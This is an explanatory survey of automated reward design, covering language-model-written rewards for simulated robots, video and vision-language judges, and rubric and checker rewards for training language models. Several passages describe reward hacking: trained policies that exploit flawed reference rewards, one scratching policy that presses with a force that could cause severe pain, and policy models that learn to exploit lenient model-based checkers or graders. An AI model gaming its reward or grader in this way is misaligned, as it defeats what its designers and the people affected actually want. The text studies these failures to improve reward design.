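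The researchers compared six of the 14 methods in BIRD: Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, R\*, CARD and RDA. RDA ranks policies with a vision-language judge instead of a fitness score. The 21 tasks came from four benchmarks. Ten were robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, and five were standard MuJoCo tasks such as hopping and swimming. Four from Assistax involved helping a person, for example by feeding them or scratching an itch. The two from HumanoidBench were walking and crawling.

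Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Every search except CARD's had five rounds of eight candidates and so trained 40 policies. CARD writes only one reward per round and used about a tenth as much training. It ran on only the Meta-World and MuJoCo tasks.

REvolve was the strongest method on every benchmark except HumanoidBench, where RDA did better. Most other differences were too small or inconsistent to rank the methods. CARD did worse than the rest, but by less than one might expect given that it used a tenth of the training.

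The researchers had to change some methods to fit the shared conditions. REvolve used benchmark scores instead of human preferences, so human judgment can't explain its lead. It also used three islands instead of 13, because with eight candidates a round, most of the 13 would have held only one reward. RF-Agent had five rounds instead of its usual 11, which may have put it at a disadvantage, since it is designed to use a long history.

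### Four choices that clearly helped

REvolve differs from Eureka in several ways, so its better results don't show which difference matters. The researchers therefore tested 30 design choices separately, adding each one to Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever it applied. They used nine tasks with five random seeds, compared each change in score with the usual variation on that task, and found that only four choices clearly helped.

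The clearest gain came from changing which version of each policy BIRD evaluates. By default, it evaluates the final policy, which can be worse than earlier versions. BIRD did better when it saved snapshots during training and evaluated the one with the highest return on the candidate reward it was trained on. This needs no fitness score and hardly any extra computing. If the reward has a loophole, though, the snapshot with the highest return may be the one that exploits it most.

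Two of the other helpful choices concern what the language model reads before it revises a reward. One gives it the last four turns of the search history, and the other summarises the feedback from training.

The fourth is to use task success as the fitness measure. This gives the search better information about what the designer wants, but it is possible only if a program can detect success.

Many popular ideas had no clear benefit, including warm starts, keeping a population of 16 surviving rewards, and evolving rewards on two islands. The island result makes REvolve's success harder to explain. REvolve's advantage may come from combining rewards or from keeping an archive of old ones, but the experiments don't settle this.

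Reporting each reward term separately didn't clearly help either, and neither did general tips on reward design. Earlier, though, separate reporting had helped Eureka in 2023, and a list of common mistakes had greatly improved Claude Haiku 4.5's rewards in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. Perhaps a stronger model needs less of this help.

These results don't prove that the other 26 choices are useless. Their effects varied from task to task, and nine tasks are too few to detect a small benefit reliably. Some of the significant results may also be false positives. If none of the 30 choices had any effect, one or two would probably still look significant at the usual 95% level.

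### A recipe made from simple parts

The researchers next tried to build a better method by changing RDA a little at a time. They tested 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks that earlier methods hadn't mastered. The result, ERA-U, makes five additions to RDA:

- The language model explains its design before writing the code, as in RF-Agent.
- The search evaluates the snapshot with the highest return on its own reward.
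- The vision-language judge scores policies on a continuous scale.
- The judge sees data about the state of the simulation as well as images.
- The search keeps its current best reward until a new one beats it.

The U in ERA-U stands for unsupervised, because the search never uses the benchmark's score. ERA-S, the supervised version, differs only in how it ranks candidates. It uses the reference reward, or Meta-World's built-in success test, instead of the judge's rating.

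ERA-S and ERA-U came first and second in the overall ranking, and kept those places when the researchers excluded the tasks used for development. Every method got the maximum score on one task. ERA-S had the highest average on nine of the other 20 tasks, but older methods had the highest on seven.

It is hard to say how much each addition contributed, because the final step in building ERA-U changed the choice of snapshot, turned off early stopping and roughly tripled the amount of training at the same time. On the four development tasks, ERA-U's success rate was 0.21 higher than RDA's, while the configuration before that step was only 0.01 higher. The separate tests are better evidence that the choice of snapshot matters.

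In many of the configurations, the researchers checked before training that each reward scored an expert's demonstration higher than random behaviour. They dropped this check, which didn't reject any of roughly 600 rewards. If a language model's rewards always pass such an easy test, screening can save training only by using a harder one. CARD's comparison of successes with failures may be hard enough, but it needs recorded examples of both.

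### More candidates or more rounds?

Revising a reward is useful only if the feedback makes the next batch better than a fresh set of drafts. The BIRD paper tested this on the ten Meta-World tasks by fixing the total number of candidate rewards Eureka could write and varying how many it wrote in each round. With 16 candidates, for example, Eureka could write them all at once without feedback, or write one and revise it 15 times.

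How the 16 candidates were arranged made little difference on seven of the ten tasks. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), writing all 16 at once gave the worst results, so feedback helped. Pushing an object showed the opposite pattern, but the difference was within the variation between runs.

A single round of 80 candidates without feedback did about as well as five rounds of 16. Its average success rate was 0.01 higher overall and 0.04 higher on the three hardest tasks, both within the margin of error. A large enough batch of first drafts apparently tends to contain a good one. Shrinking or growing the rounds as the search went on also made little difference.

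Ma and colleagues found a clearer benefit from revision in 2023, perhaps because GPT-4's first drafts left more room for improvement than Claude Opus 5's. Many of the Meta-World tasks were also easy enough to solve without revision.

### Better policies without the benchmark's reward

If the search improves policies, it might do so by gradually rediscovering the benchmark's reference reward. The researchers tested this with EPIC, a distance between reward functions introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). EPIC compares rewards directly, without training a policy.

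*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) explains the calculation in two stages. The first puts both rewards into a standard form that removes any potential-based shaping. The second measures how closely they rise and fall together over a sample of state changes. If ρ is their correlation, the distance is

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Two rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping, a positive scaling factor or a constant have a distance of 0. Unrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71, and exact opposites have a distance of 1.

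On Meta-World, Eureka, RDA and CARD produced rewards at a distance of about 0.2 from the reference reward, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. Random rewards were at a distance of about 0.65. But the distance didn't shrink over five rounds. Across 40 combinations of method and Meta-World task, it fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten. On MuJoCo, only CARD's rewards moved closer on average. The distance also had almost no relation to how well the resulting policy performed.

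Sorg and colleagues argued in 2010 that the best reward for a limited learner can differ from the designer's measure of success. If so, a search may improve on a reference reward by moving away from it, since the reference is just one person's attempt to help an agent learn.

EPIC has limits as a test of quality. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* proves that the distance bounds the return an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. But *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of this type is "sound", meaning a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the range of returns the agent could get. BIRD also sampled state changes from policies that were already competent, and two rewards could be similar for competent behaviour but differ for the strange behaviour that exploits a loophole.

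### How the original claims compare

| Method | Result in its own paper | Result in BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| REvolve | Better than Eureka on three tasks, with two seeds | Strongest on three of four benchmarks |
| RF-Agent | Better than earlier methods across 17 tasks | No consistent advantage over Eureka |
| CARD | Matched or beat Eureka on 12 tasks | Worse than the others, with about a tenth of the training |

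The original papers' results could still be correct for the conditions they tested. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4, for example, and a check that catches GPT-4's mistakes may find few in Claude Opus 5's code. Inventors also tend to know their own method better than the ones they compare it with, and this applies to ERA-U and ERA-S too, since their inventors ran the comparison. BIRD doesn't test R²E or EvoNav, and it implements ROSKA and LaRes but leaves them out of the main comparison.

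BIRD covers only robotics, and one model wrote all the rewards in the comparison. A weaker model might benefit more from extra feedback or a wider search. The benchmarks are also public, so their tasks or reference rewards may have been in the model's training text. That could make first drafts unusually good and leave later rounds less to improve. The study didn't cover ways to make the search more efficient, which is the main purpose of CARD, ROSKA and LaRes.

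### Improving the designer

The BIRD researchers improved their search procedure partly by hand, choosing which configuration to try next. An AI system can also do some of this work. DERL trains the model that proposes rewards. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged and lets it rewrite the program around it.

A hyperagent is a program with two parts. One does a task, such as writing a reward function, and the other edits the program to make it better at the task. The editing part can also change its own code, so the hyperagent can improve how it makes improvements. The system keeps an archive of earlier versions and usually picks a successful one to modify next, with some preference for versions it hasn't modified often.

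In the robotics experiment, hyperagents practised writing rewards that taught a simulated four-legged robot to walk forward. In the test, they had to write a reward that made the robot raise its torso as high as possible, with no chance to revise it. A reward for walking doesn't teach a robot to jump, so they couldn't succeed by reusing a reward from practice.

| Program | Median test score (95% interval) |
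|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.060 |
| Full hyperagent system | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Editing part fixed | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.116 (0–0.348) |
| Earlier system, customised by people for the task | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

Training the robot directly on the torso-height measure gave a score of 0.348, slightly lower than the full system's. The hyperagents' rewards usually made the robot jump. The customised system's rewards often led it to stand tall instead, a decent but suboptimal strategy.

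Much of the improvement over the starting program may have come from fairly ordinary knowledge. The starting program's code often failed to run because it used variables that didn't exist. Later versions kept notes on which variables were valid, how the simulator worked and how large different rewards should be. These notes resemble the list of common mistakes that had helped Haiku, but the hyperagent compiled them itself.

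Each median comes from only five runs, all on the same test task. The full system did significantly better than the version with a fixed editing part, but its lead over the customised system wasn't statistically significant. People kept the simulator and the measure of torso height fixed, so the hyperagent could change how it wrote rewards but not how the experiment scored the robot.

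## What guides the search when success is hard to score?

A program can score a robot's jump automatically because the simulator outputs the height of the torso at every step, but simulators don't output a measure of how well a robot trots or how comfortably it scratches a patient's arm. A reward search still needs a fitness measure for such tasks, so automating the reward moves the difficult part of the specification into the fitness measure.

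Writing a fitness function instead of a reward function can be a good choice, since a test for whether a cabinet is open is far easier to write than a dense reward that teaches a robot arm to open it. But the search favours policies that the fitness function mistakenly scores too high, so its errors don't cancel out over many candidates.

Training gives some protection against flaws in the fitness measure, since it maximises the candidate reward and not the fitness. A policy will exploit such a flaw only if a candidate reward happens to encourage the behaviour that exploits it. This becomes more likely as the search tries more candidates.

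### Two scores that disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the problem precise by comparing two reward functions, a proxy and the true reward. Let J_proxy(π) and J_true(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under each. For a given environment and set of policies, the pair is hackable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

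$$J_{proxy}(\pi) < J_{proxy}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{true}(\pi) > J_{true}(\pi')$$

The proxy and true rewards are unhackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy π in the set to another, π′, never improves the proxy score while making the true score worse.

In the example of the robot arm and its cube, the proxy is the share of attempts that end in a successful hold. The designer might actually value an attempt at 1 for a successful hold, minus 0.2 for every jerk violent enough to hurt someone.

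| Policy | Successful holds | Violent jerks per attempt | Proxy | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady arm | 80% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Jerky arm | 90% | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A search that uses the proxy as its fitness keeps the reward that produced the jerky arm. If the only available policies were the steady arm and one that never moves, the same two scores would be unhackable, because both rank the steady arm higher. So a fitness can work with a weak learner and fail with a stronger one that can reach more policies, much as larger networks learned the parked-car trick in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation.

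Skalse and colleagues proved that hackability is almost unavoidable when the policy set contains every possible policy, including random ones. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one gives every policy the same return. A policy's return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there (with discounting). If neither condition holds, some small shift in those frequencies raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other.

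The theorem doesn't cover how much worse the true score gets or whether any search would find the bad policy. A designer also can't use the definition as a test, because anyone who had the true reward written down would use it as the fitness. In practice, researchers look for a substitute that is harder to exploit than a success formula.

### Scoring an instruction in parts

The Reward Design Agent (RDA), from Lee and colleagues, scores how well a policy's behaviour matches an instruction. In one task, a humanoid has to walk to a package, stand behind it, stay in contact with it and push it to a goal. A vision-language model splits the instruction into subtasks and writes reward functions with a term for each subtask. After training, the model examines several episodes from each policy and gives every subtask 1 for success, 0.5 for partial success or 0 for failure, with a written explanation.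 The policy's fitness is the average of these scores.

Suppose there are four subtasks, one for each part of the instruction. A humanoid that walks up to the package and throws it to the goal might score 1, 1, 0 and 0, averaging 0.5. One that pushes the package correctly but stops just short of the goal might score 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, averaging 0.875. A plain success test would rank the first humanoid higher, because only its package reaches the goal.

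The explanations also guide revision. In one run, the humanoid leaned its torso against the box and shoved it. The judge gave the hand-contact subtask 0.5, and the model rewrote that subtask to require both hands on the box throughout. It then changed the code to multiply the reward for moving the box by the smaller of the two hands' contact values, so a humanoid with only one hand on the box earns nothing for moving it.

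On this task, RDA's policies reached a 100% success rate within the first two rounds. A search guided only by success would then have had nothing left to improve, but RDA kept revising, and its alignment score rose from 0.30 to 0.68 by the fifth round. Eureka's alignment score was 0.28.

Lee and colleagues measured alignment by having GPT-4.1 rate five videos of each final policy, four times per video, on a five-point scale. They then converted the ratings to a score between 0 and 1. Eureka used the same instructions, language model and training budget as RDA.

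| Tasks | Method | Alignment | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks (ManiSkill) | RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 4 humanoid tasks (HumanoidBench) | RDA | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| | Eureka | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The two methods performed similarly on the tabletop tasks, where there are few strange ways to succeed. On the humanoid tasks, RDA followed the instructions much better but completed the tasks less often. Someone who only needs the package to reach the goal might reasonably prefer Eureka's policies.

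To find out where the improvement came from, Lee and colleagues added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time on two tasks, delivering the package and plugging in a charger. Starting each policy from the best earlier one raised alignment from 0.31 to only 0.35. Adding the analysis of trained behaviour raised it to 0.82. Splitting the instruction into subtasks then added only 0.02, although it raised the success rate from 0.83 to 1.00. Analysing the behaviour appears to matter far more for alignment than splitting the instruction.

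These results depend on GPT-4.1's final ratings of policies found in a search guided by GPT-5, and no people took part in either step. If both models fail to detect the same fault, the alignment score can rise even if the behaviour doesn't improve, as happens with over-optimised reward models.

### Choosing between clips of a race

Having a judge compare two clips, rather than score each one, avoids the need to apply the same standard to every clip. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used comparisons to design rewards from text instructions for agents that drive in the racing game Gran Turismo 7.

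In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a language model writes candidate rewards, and a filter sends only those most consistent with earlier preferences on to training. A vision-language model then describes clips of the trained agents in pairs, and a language model chooses the better agent from the descriptions. The Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into a ranking, and a person gives feedback on the winner. This takes little human attention, but anything the descriptions leave out can't affect the language model's choice.

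The comparison agent was GT Sophy, a champion-level racing agent with a human-designed reward. This is a tougher standard than a benchmark's built-in reward. The researchers report that the system's agents were competitive with GT Sophy, but don't claim that they were better. The system could also produce novel behaviours.

The result comes from combining model-written rewards, model preferences and human feedback, so it doesn't show that models could have done the job without human feedback. The BIRD software includes a version that replaces the person with a language model, but its main comparison of methods leaves that version out.

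### Searching for a gait

In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) call the difference between the behaviour a user asked for and the behaviour a policy learned the "behavioral gap". For example, a user might want a four-legged robot to trot, moving diagonally opposite legs together, but a reward function based on forward motion would also give a high reward if the robot pulled itself along with its front legs and dragged the back ones.

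Their system keeps every experiment in a tree. Each record contains the reward, the trained policy, the change tested and its predicted effect, simulator measurements, and a video model's description of the result. A language model proposes an earlier reward to revisit and a change to make. A second call to the model criticises the proposal, and a third turns the proposal and criticism into a plan. The system needs no numerical fitness score. At the end, it compares the written descriptions and returns the policy that best matches the request.

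Sadikoglu and colleagues tested ROOT on seven tasks with four simulated robots. Three video models, none of which had guided the search, rated the final policies. ROOT averaged 4.14 out of 5, and the strongest of five other methods averaged 3.56. People also compared pairs of videos for three of the gaits. Leaving out ties, they chose ROOT's video in 51% (barely above chance) to 63% of cases, depending on the gait.

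The trotting results are a reason to be cautious about video judges. The table compares the judges' ratings with a gait score calculated from the simulator's data. LAPP learns from a language model's preferences between stretches of behaviour. It was tested here without the hand-written reward it normally includes.

| Method | Video models' rating (out of 5) | Gait score |
|---|---|---|
| ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% |
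| Eureka | 4.67 | 79.6% |
| CARD | 4.67 | 79.5% |
| Language to Rewards | 4.61 | 9.8% |
| Text2Reward | 4.50 | 78.1% |
| LAPP | 3.94 | 0.0% |

The video models rated Language to Rewards almost level with the best methods and gave LAPP nearly 4 out of 5, despite its gait score of zero. But the gait score is harsh because it multiplies four numbers, for staying up, keeping to the commanded speed, foot contacts and smoothness. A robot that gets 0.9 on all four scores 66%, and one that gets 0.1 on one and is perfect on the rest scores 10%. A good trot at the wrong speed could therefore get a low gait score and still deserve a 4.61 from models that rated only posture and coordination. Even so, Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that the models' ratings can't establish correct coordination by themselves.

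The measurements can mislead too. When a four-legged robot had to crawl sideways like a crab, Text2Reward's policy matched the target pattern of foot contacts 65% of the time and ROOT's only 48%. But foot contacts are only part of what makes a movement look like a crab's. The video models rated ROOT's policy much higher, 4.44 against 2.72, and people preferred ROOT's crab-crawl to those of the other methods taken together.

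Past experiments and video feedback both seem to help the search. On three gaits, the average rating fell from 3.98 to 2.80 when the system had no access to past experiments, and to 1.84 when it lost the video feedback as well. The researchers didn't remove the video feedback alone, so its value to the complete system is unclear.

### Two people check the scores

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a small study of whether policies with high benchmark scores behave as people want. Two of its authors watched 257 clips of policies from the automated searches. They rated each clip for completion (whether the robot achieved the task) and, on most tasks, for naturalness (whether it did so in the way the rater expected). They knew the study's purpose but not which method had produced each clip. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores for the same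 episodes, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo (hopping, swimming and similar) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax (helping a person) | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two lowest correlations seem to have opposite causes. On HumanoidBench, the reference reward scored some unnatural movement too highly. Its walking reward multiplies terms for upright posture, forward speed and low effort, none of which requires anything like a human walk. Of 67 trained policies for walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward. All nine looked unnatural to the raters, and some flailed frantically.

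Those nine policies might have shown only that reinforcement learning finds odd solutions, so the researchers also wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards, and the other rocked in place. Both received about as much reward as the trained policies, so the fault lies in the reference reward.

On Assistax, the human raters scored the robot arm too generously. The arm reached the person and held a plausible pose, but from the camera's distance the raters often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching its target. The benchmark measures contact directly, so its lower scores are probably more accurate.

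The worst case was a policy for scratching an itch. It earned at least 75% of the reference reward, yet at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. The paper cites a robot safety standard to show that this could cause severe pain. The Assistax benchmark has a separate reward meant to reflect human preferences, and the policy scored poorly on it. That reward could have exposed the problem, but the search wasn't using it.

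Two raters are too few to establish how people in general would judge these robots, and the interval around the Assistax correlation runs from 0.00 to 0.76. The hopping and the excessive force still show that a reward can be hacked, because that takes only one clear example.

### What a video leaves out

A judge that has only a picture can't tell how hard a tool is pressing on a simulated arm made of rigid parts, however capable the judge is. A gentle touch and a crushing one can put the tool in exactly the same place, and the rigid arm doesn't dent or redden as real skin would.

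Estimating speed from video requires knowing how much time has passed between frames and how far the robot has moved against the background. BIRD gives its video judge 20 evenly spaced frames from each episode. An episode on Assistax or HumanoidBench lasts 1,000 steps, so the frames are about 50 steps apart. A violent jerk that lasts ten steps can fall between two frames. If a stride takes 25 steps, successive frames show the legs in nearly the same position, and a running robot may appear to be holding a pose. Extra frames would solve only part of the problem, because the human raters watched moving video and still found speed difficult to judge.

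Judges also make mistakes about things that are visible. Li and colleagues cite the FailBench test, in which 13 detectors based on vision-language models judged whether a robot had succeeded at handling objects. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. This measure averages the accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing would give 0.5.

In the BIRD study, the video judge, Claude Opus 5, made its largest errors on good policies. The human ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.23 on average, whether the policy was poor, middling or good. The judge was about as accurate as the humans on poor policies and slightly more accurate on middling ones, but its average difference from the benchmark score rose to about 0.42 on good ones. Late in a search, most of the remaining candidates are good, so the judge's ranking becomes less reliable as the differences between them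 get smaller.

### Giving the judge measurements

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends giving the judge measurements that the camera doesn't capture, such as the robot's velocity when the task is about speed. ROOT goes further by instructing its language model to rely on the measured motion when it conflicts with the description of a video.

Along with the images, RDA's judge receives the value of each term in the candidate reward at each step. These values helped it detect the weak hand contact in the package task. But a reward with no term for force produces no record of force, so the judge lacks the information that would reveal the omission. ERA-U's judge receives readings directly from the simulator, which don't depend on which terms the reward includes.

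A designer who knows which variable matters may not need a judge. For example, a line of code can check at every step how hard a policy presses and reject any policy that exceeds a set limit. A judge is more useful for catching faults that nobody thought to measure.

### Keeping people in the search

People are slower than models but can notice when the evaluation itself is wrong. In the BIRD study, the video judge scored clips in which the camera angle hid the task's outcome. Human inspection exposed the problem, and the researchers rendered the clips again. They also found inaccurate task descriptions. Li and colleagues give a similar example from OpenRUA, a system that writes programs for robots. In about a quarter of the failed episodes its developers analysed, the success test required something the instruction didn't mention or contradicted the instruction. A better judge of robot behaviour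 wouldn't correct either kind of mistake.

A search with 40 policies and several episodes for each produces many clips, so someone has to choose which ones a person will review. The BIRD data give little support for having raters report their confidence and reviewing only the low-confidence ratings. Ratings made with high confidence differed from the benchmark score by about 0.19 on average, those with medium confidence by 0.32 and those with low confidence by 0.27, so this approach would have missed the medium-confidence ratings, which were the least accurate. The differences between groups are within the margin of error, so the data are at most weak evidence for reviewing every rating that isn't high-confidence.

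If a model judge is least reliable on good policies, people could leave the obvious failures to it and compare the last few candidates themselves. The Gran Turismo system does something close to this, since it collects human feedback on the winner. REvolve requires much more human effort because people's preferences provide the fitness throughout its search. Neither arrangement would reliably have caught the painful scratching, because people can't see force in a video either and would also need the force readings.

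### Scoring how the robot does the task

Most task descriptions specify what the robot should achieve but not how. The designer can instead make the fitness depend on how the robot does the task. For the cube, the designer could subtract a penalty p for each violent jerk. The steady arm still scores 0.8 and the jerky arm scores 0.9 − 2p, so the steady arm wins if p is greater than 0.05. A smaller penalty leaves the ranking unchanged. The designer has to decide how many extra successes would justify a jerk. Designers of driving rewards got the same kind of judgement wrong when they set the penalty for a crash.

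*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* predicts that better search methods will widen the gap between benchmark scores and natural behaviour unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. The paper doesn't test this hypothesis, but the gap already exists in its sample, where 11 of the 75 clips (15%) that raters gave a high completion rating had a low naturalness rating.

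Naturalness is harder to score than completion, even for people. When both raters saw the same clip, their scores correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness, though these figures come from just 24 and 17 clips. They agreed readily about the humanoids, giving the lowest possible naturalness score in 70 of 73 ratings, all with high confidence. They were less sure about robot arms, perhaps because people have firmer expectations about how a body walks than about how a mechanical arm should open a drawer.

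A designer who cares how a movement is performed may therefore do better to describe it than to ask a judge whether it looks natural. ROOT's request for a trot specified that diagonally opposite legs should move together, with the two pairs alternating, at a steady forward speed. A person can check for that pattern in a video, and a program can check for it using the foot contacts.

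## How are rewards for training language models generated by algorithms?

People need more than one kind of reward to train language models because a program can check the results of only some of the tasks. It can check the answer to a sum as easily as it can check a robot's trot from its foot contacts, but it can't check whether medical advice is sound.

When the policy is a language model, an episode is one answer to a prompt, or a session in which the model searches the web or runs code before it answers. The reward usually arrives once, at the end. It can come from a checker program, a reward model fitted to people's choices, or a second language model that grades the answer against a rubric.

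| Source of the reward | What people usually supply | What an algorithm can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Checker program | The rule for comparing answers, and the correct answers | Test cases for code |
| Learned reward model | The question for the raters, and their choices | The scoring function |
| Rubric and grader | Instructions for writing criteria, often a reference answer | The criteria, and the verdict on each one |

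Most of the experiments below use a training algorithm called GRPO. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

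### Checkers and their mistakes

A checker for mathematics compares the model's final answer with the correct one and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A checker for code runs the model's program on test cases. Researchers call rewards computed this way verifiable rewards.

Writing good test cases takes a lot of work, so several groups have automated it. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) generates tests from the problem statement and a set of correct programs. *HarnessLLM* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write tests, rewarding it when its tests separate correct programs from buggy ones. This model therefore learns to produce part of another model's reward.

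Checkers can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared a rule-based checker with a language-model checker on 500 mathematics answers. The rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The language model rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. In one case, the rule-based checker rejected 0.028672 even though it equals the expected answer, 448/15625. In another, the language model accepted an answer that consisted mostly of empty answer boxes.

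A checker wastes good answers when it rejects them, but the policy can learn to exploit a checker that accepts wrong ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model-based checkers were more accurate than rules on a fixed set of answers but more open to reward hacking during training. It recommends using rules where they work well and adding a model where rules alone reject too many correct answers. *TinyV* (2025) adds a small model to correct the rules' wrongful rejections.

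### How a model writes a rubric

Rubrics extend this approach to questions without a single correct answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave a language model a question and a reference answer, and had it write 7 to 20 criteria for that question alone. The model labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A grader then read the policy's answer and decided whether it met each criterion. With w as the weight of a criterion and c as 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

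$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose a rubric has three criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 1. An answer that meets the first and third gets (3 + 1)/6, or about 0.67, while one that meets the second and third gets (2 + 1)/6, or 0.5, so GRPO favours the first answer. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand, at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. In a second version, which did best overall, the grader saw the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10, so nobody had to choose numerical weights.

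One of the published examples shows how a rubric can go wrong. The question is about the solubility of boric acid and about "immulcifiers", presumably a mistake for emulsifiers. The one-sentence reference answer is that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The model turned this into seven criteria, including one labelled "important" that requires an explanation of immulcifiers. With the hand-set weights, an answer that meets every other criterion but doesn't explain immulcifiers loses 0.7 out of 5.3, or 13% of the reward.

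Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical prompts and another on about 20,000 science prompts. Their main baseline was a grader that scored answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric or a reference answer. In relative terms, the best rubric method improved on this baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by 7% on multiple-choice science questions. Rubrics written for each prompt did better than a single list of general criteria used for every prompt.

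A smaller experiment trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's overall score, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Grader's overall score, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
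| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Much of the improvement came from the reference answer. Showing it to the grader added 7.8 points, and turning it into a rubric added another 4.2. Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric method scored 32.0%, compared with 31.7% for grading against a reference answer, although they describe the rubric method as significantly better. The model-written rubric did about as well as the human-written one, provided the model had a good answer to work from.

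Removing the pitfalls did not change the score, and removing the importance labels raised it slightly. The researchers suggest that a model has difficulty predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and the HealthBench evaluation, so part of the gain could come from answers that suit this grader. This problem largely doesn't affect the multiple-choice results, where the gain was much smaller.

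Rubrics can also supplement a checker. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study that used a checker for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The combination did better than either reward alone.

### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed rubric can become useless once every answer meets it, and it can't penalise a trick that the policy discovers later. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, revised the rubrics throughout training. Their policy, a model with 8 billion parameters, learned to search for sources and write long answers with citations. The method works as follows:

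1. Before training, a program searches the web for each question, and GPT-4.1 writes some criteria based on the results. These stay in use throughout.
2. At each training step, the policy does its own searches and writes several answers.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the answers, the material the policy found and the current criteria, then writes new criteria. Some reward useful information that the rubric doesn't yet cover. Others penalise bad habits, such as copying passages word for word to make the citations look accurate.
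4. GPT-4.1-mini gives each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion.
5. The program deletes any new criterion on which all the answers scored the same. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps those at the top.

Suppose four answers score 1, 1, 1 and 1 on one criterion, 1, 1, 1 and 0.5 on a second, and 1, 0, 1 and 0 on a third. The standard deviations are 0, 0.22 and 0.5. The first criterion is dropped, and the third ranks highest because it separates the answers most.

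DR Tulu's policy first learned from 16,000 example sessions, most of them generated by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning then raised its average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 64.9, and the best earlier open model, Tongyi DeepResearch, scored 50.0. But Tongyi's model doesn't produce citations, which greatly lowered its score on one benchmark. Without that benchmark, DR Tulu's lead over it shrinks from 15.6 points to 6.8.

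Revising the rubrics accounts for only a small part of the gain. In a separate comparison, training with only the initial criteria lowered the average by up to 2 points, although the gap widened as training went on. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher reward in training didn't always lead to a higher benchmark score.

### Training a model to propose rewards

DERL, which Cheng and colleagues first posted in December 2025, tests whole reward formulas by training policies on them and measuring the results, which neither rubric method does for its criteria. Its inner loop trains the policies, and its outer loop trains the small language model that proposes the formulas.

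The proposer writes eight formulas at a time. The policies train on 80% of the training tasks, and their success on the remaining 20% determines the formulas' scores. A formula that doesn't run scores 0. GRPO updates both the policies and the proposer.

People write the ingredients. For mathematics there are four, each worth 1 or 0: the answer is correct, the answer is in a box, the text contains markers such as "Step 1", and the correct answer appears somewhere in the text. One formula that DERL found was

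$$g_1 + 0.5\,g_2 + 0.1\,(g_3 + g_4)$$

Under DERL's formula, a correct answer in the right format earns 1.7, and a wrong answer in the same format earns 0.6, about a third as much. With a plain average of the four ingredients, the wrong answer would earn half as much as the correct one. This difference may help explain why the plain average lowered accuracy on the harder of two mathematics benchmarks, while DERL's formula raised it slightly.

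DERL had an advantage in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, as well as on household tasks. The table gives success rates for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Reward | Familiar task types | New task types |
|---|---|---|
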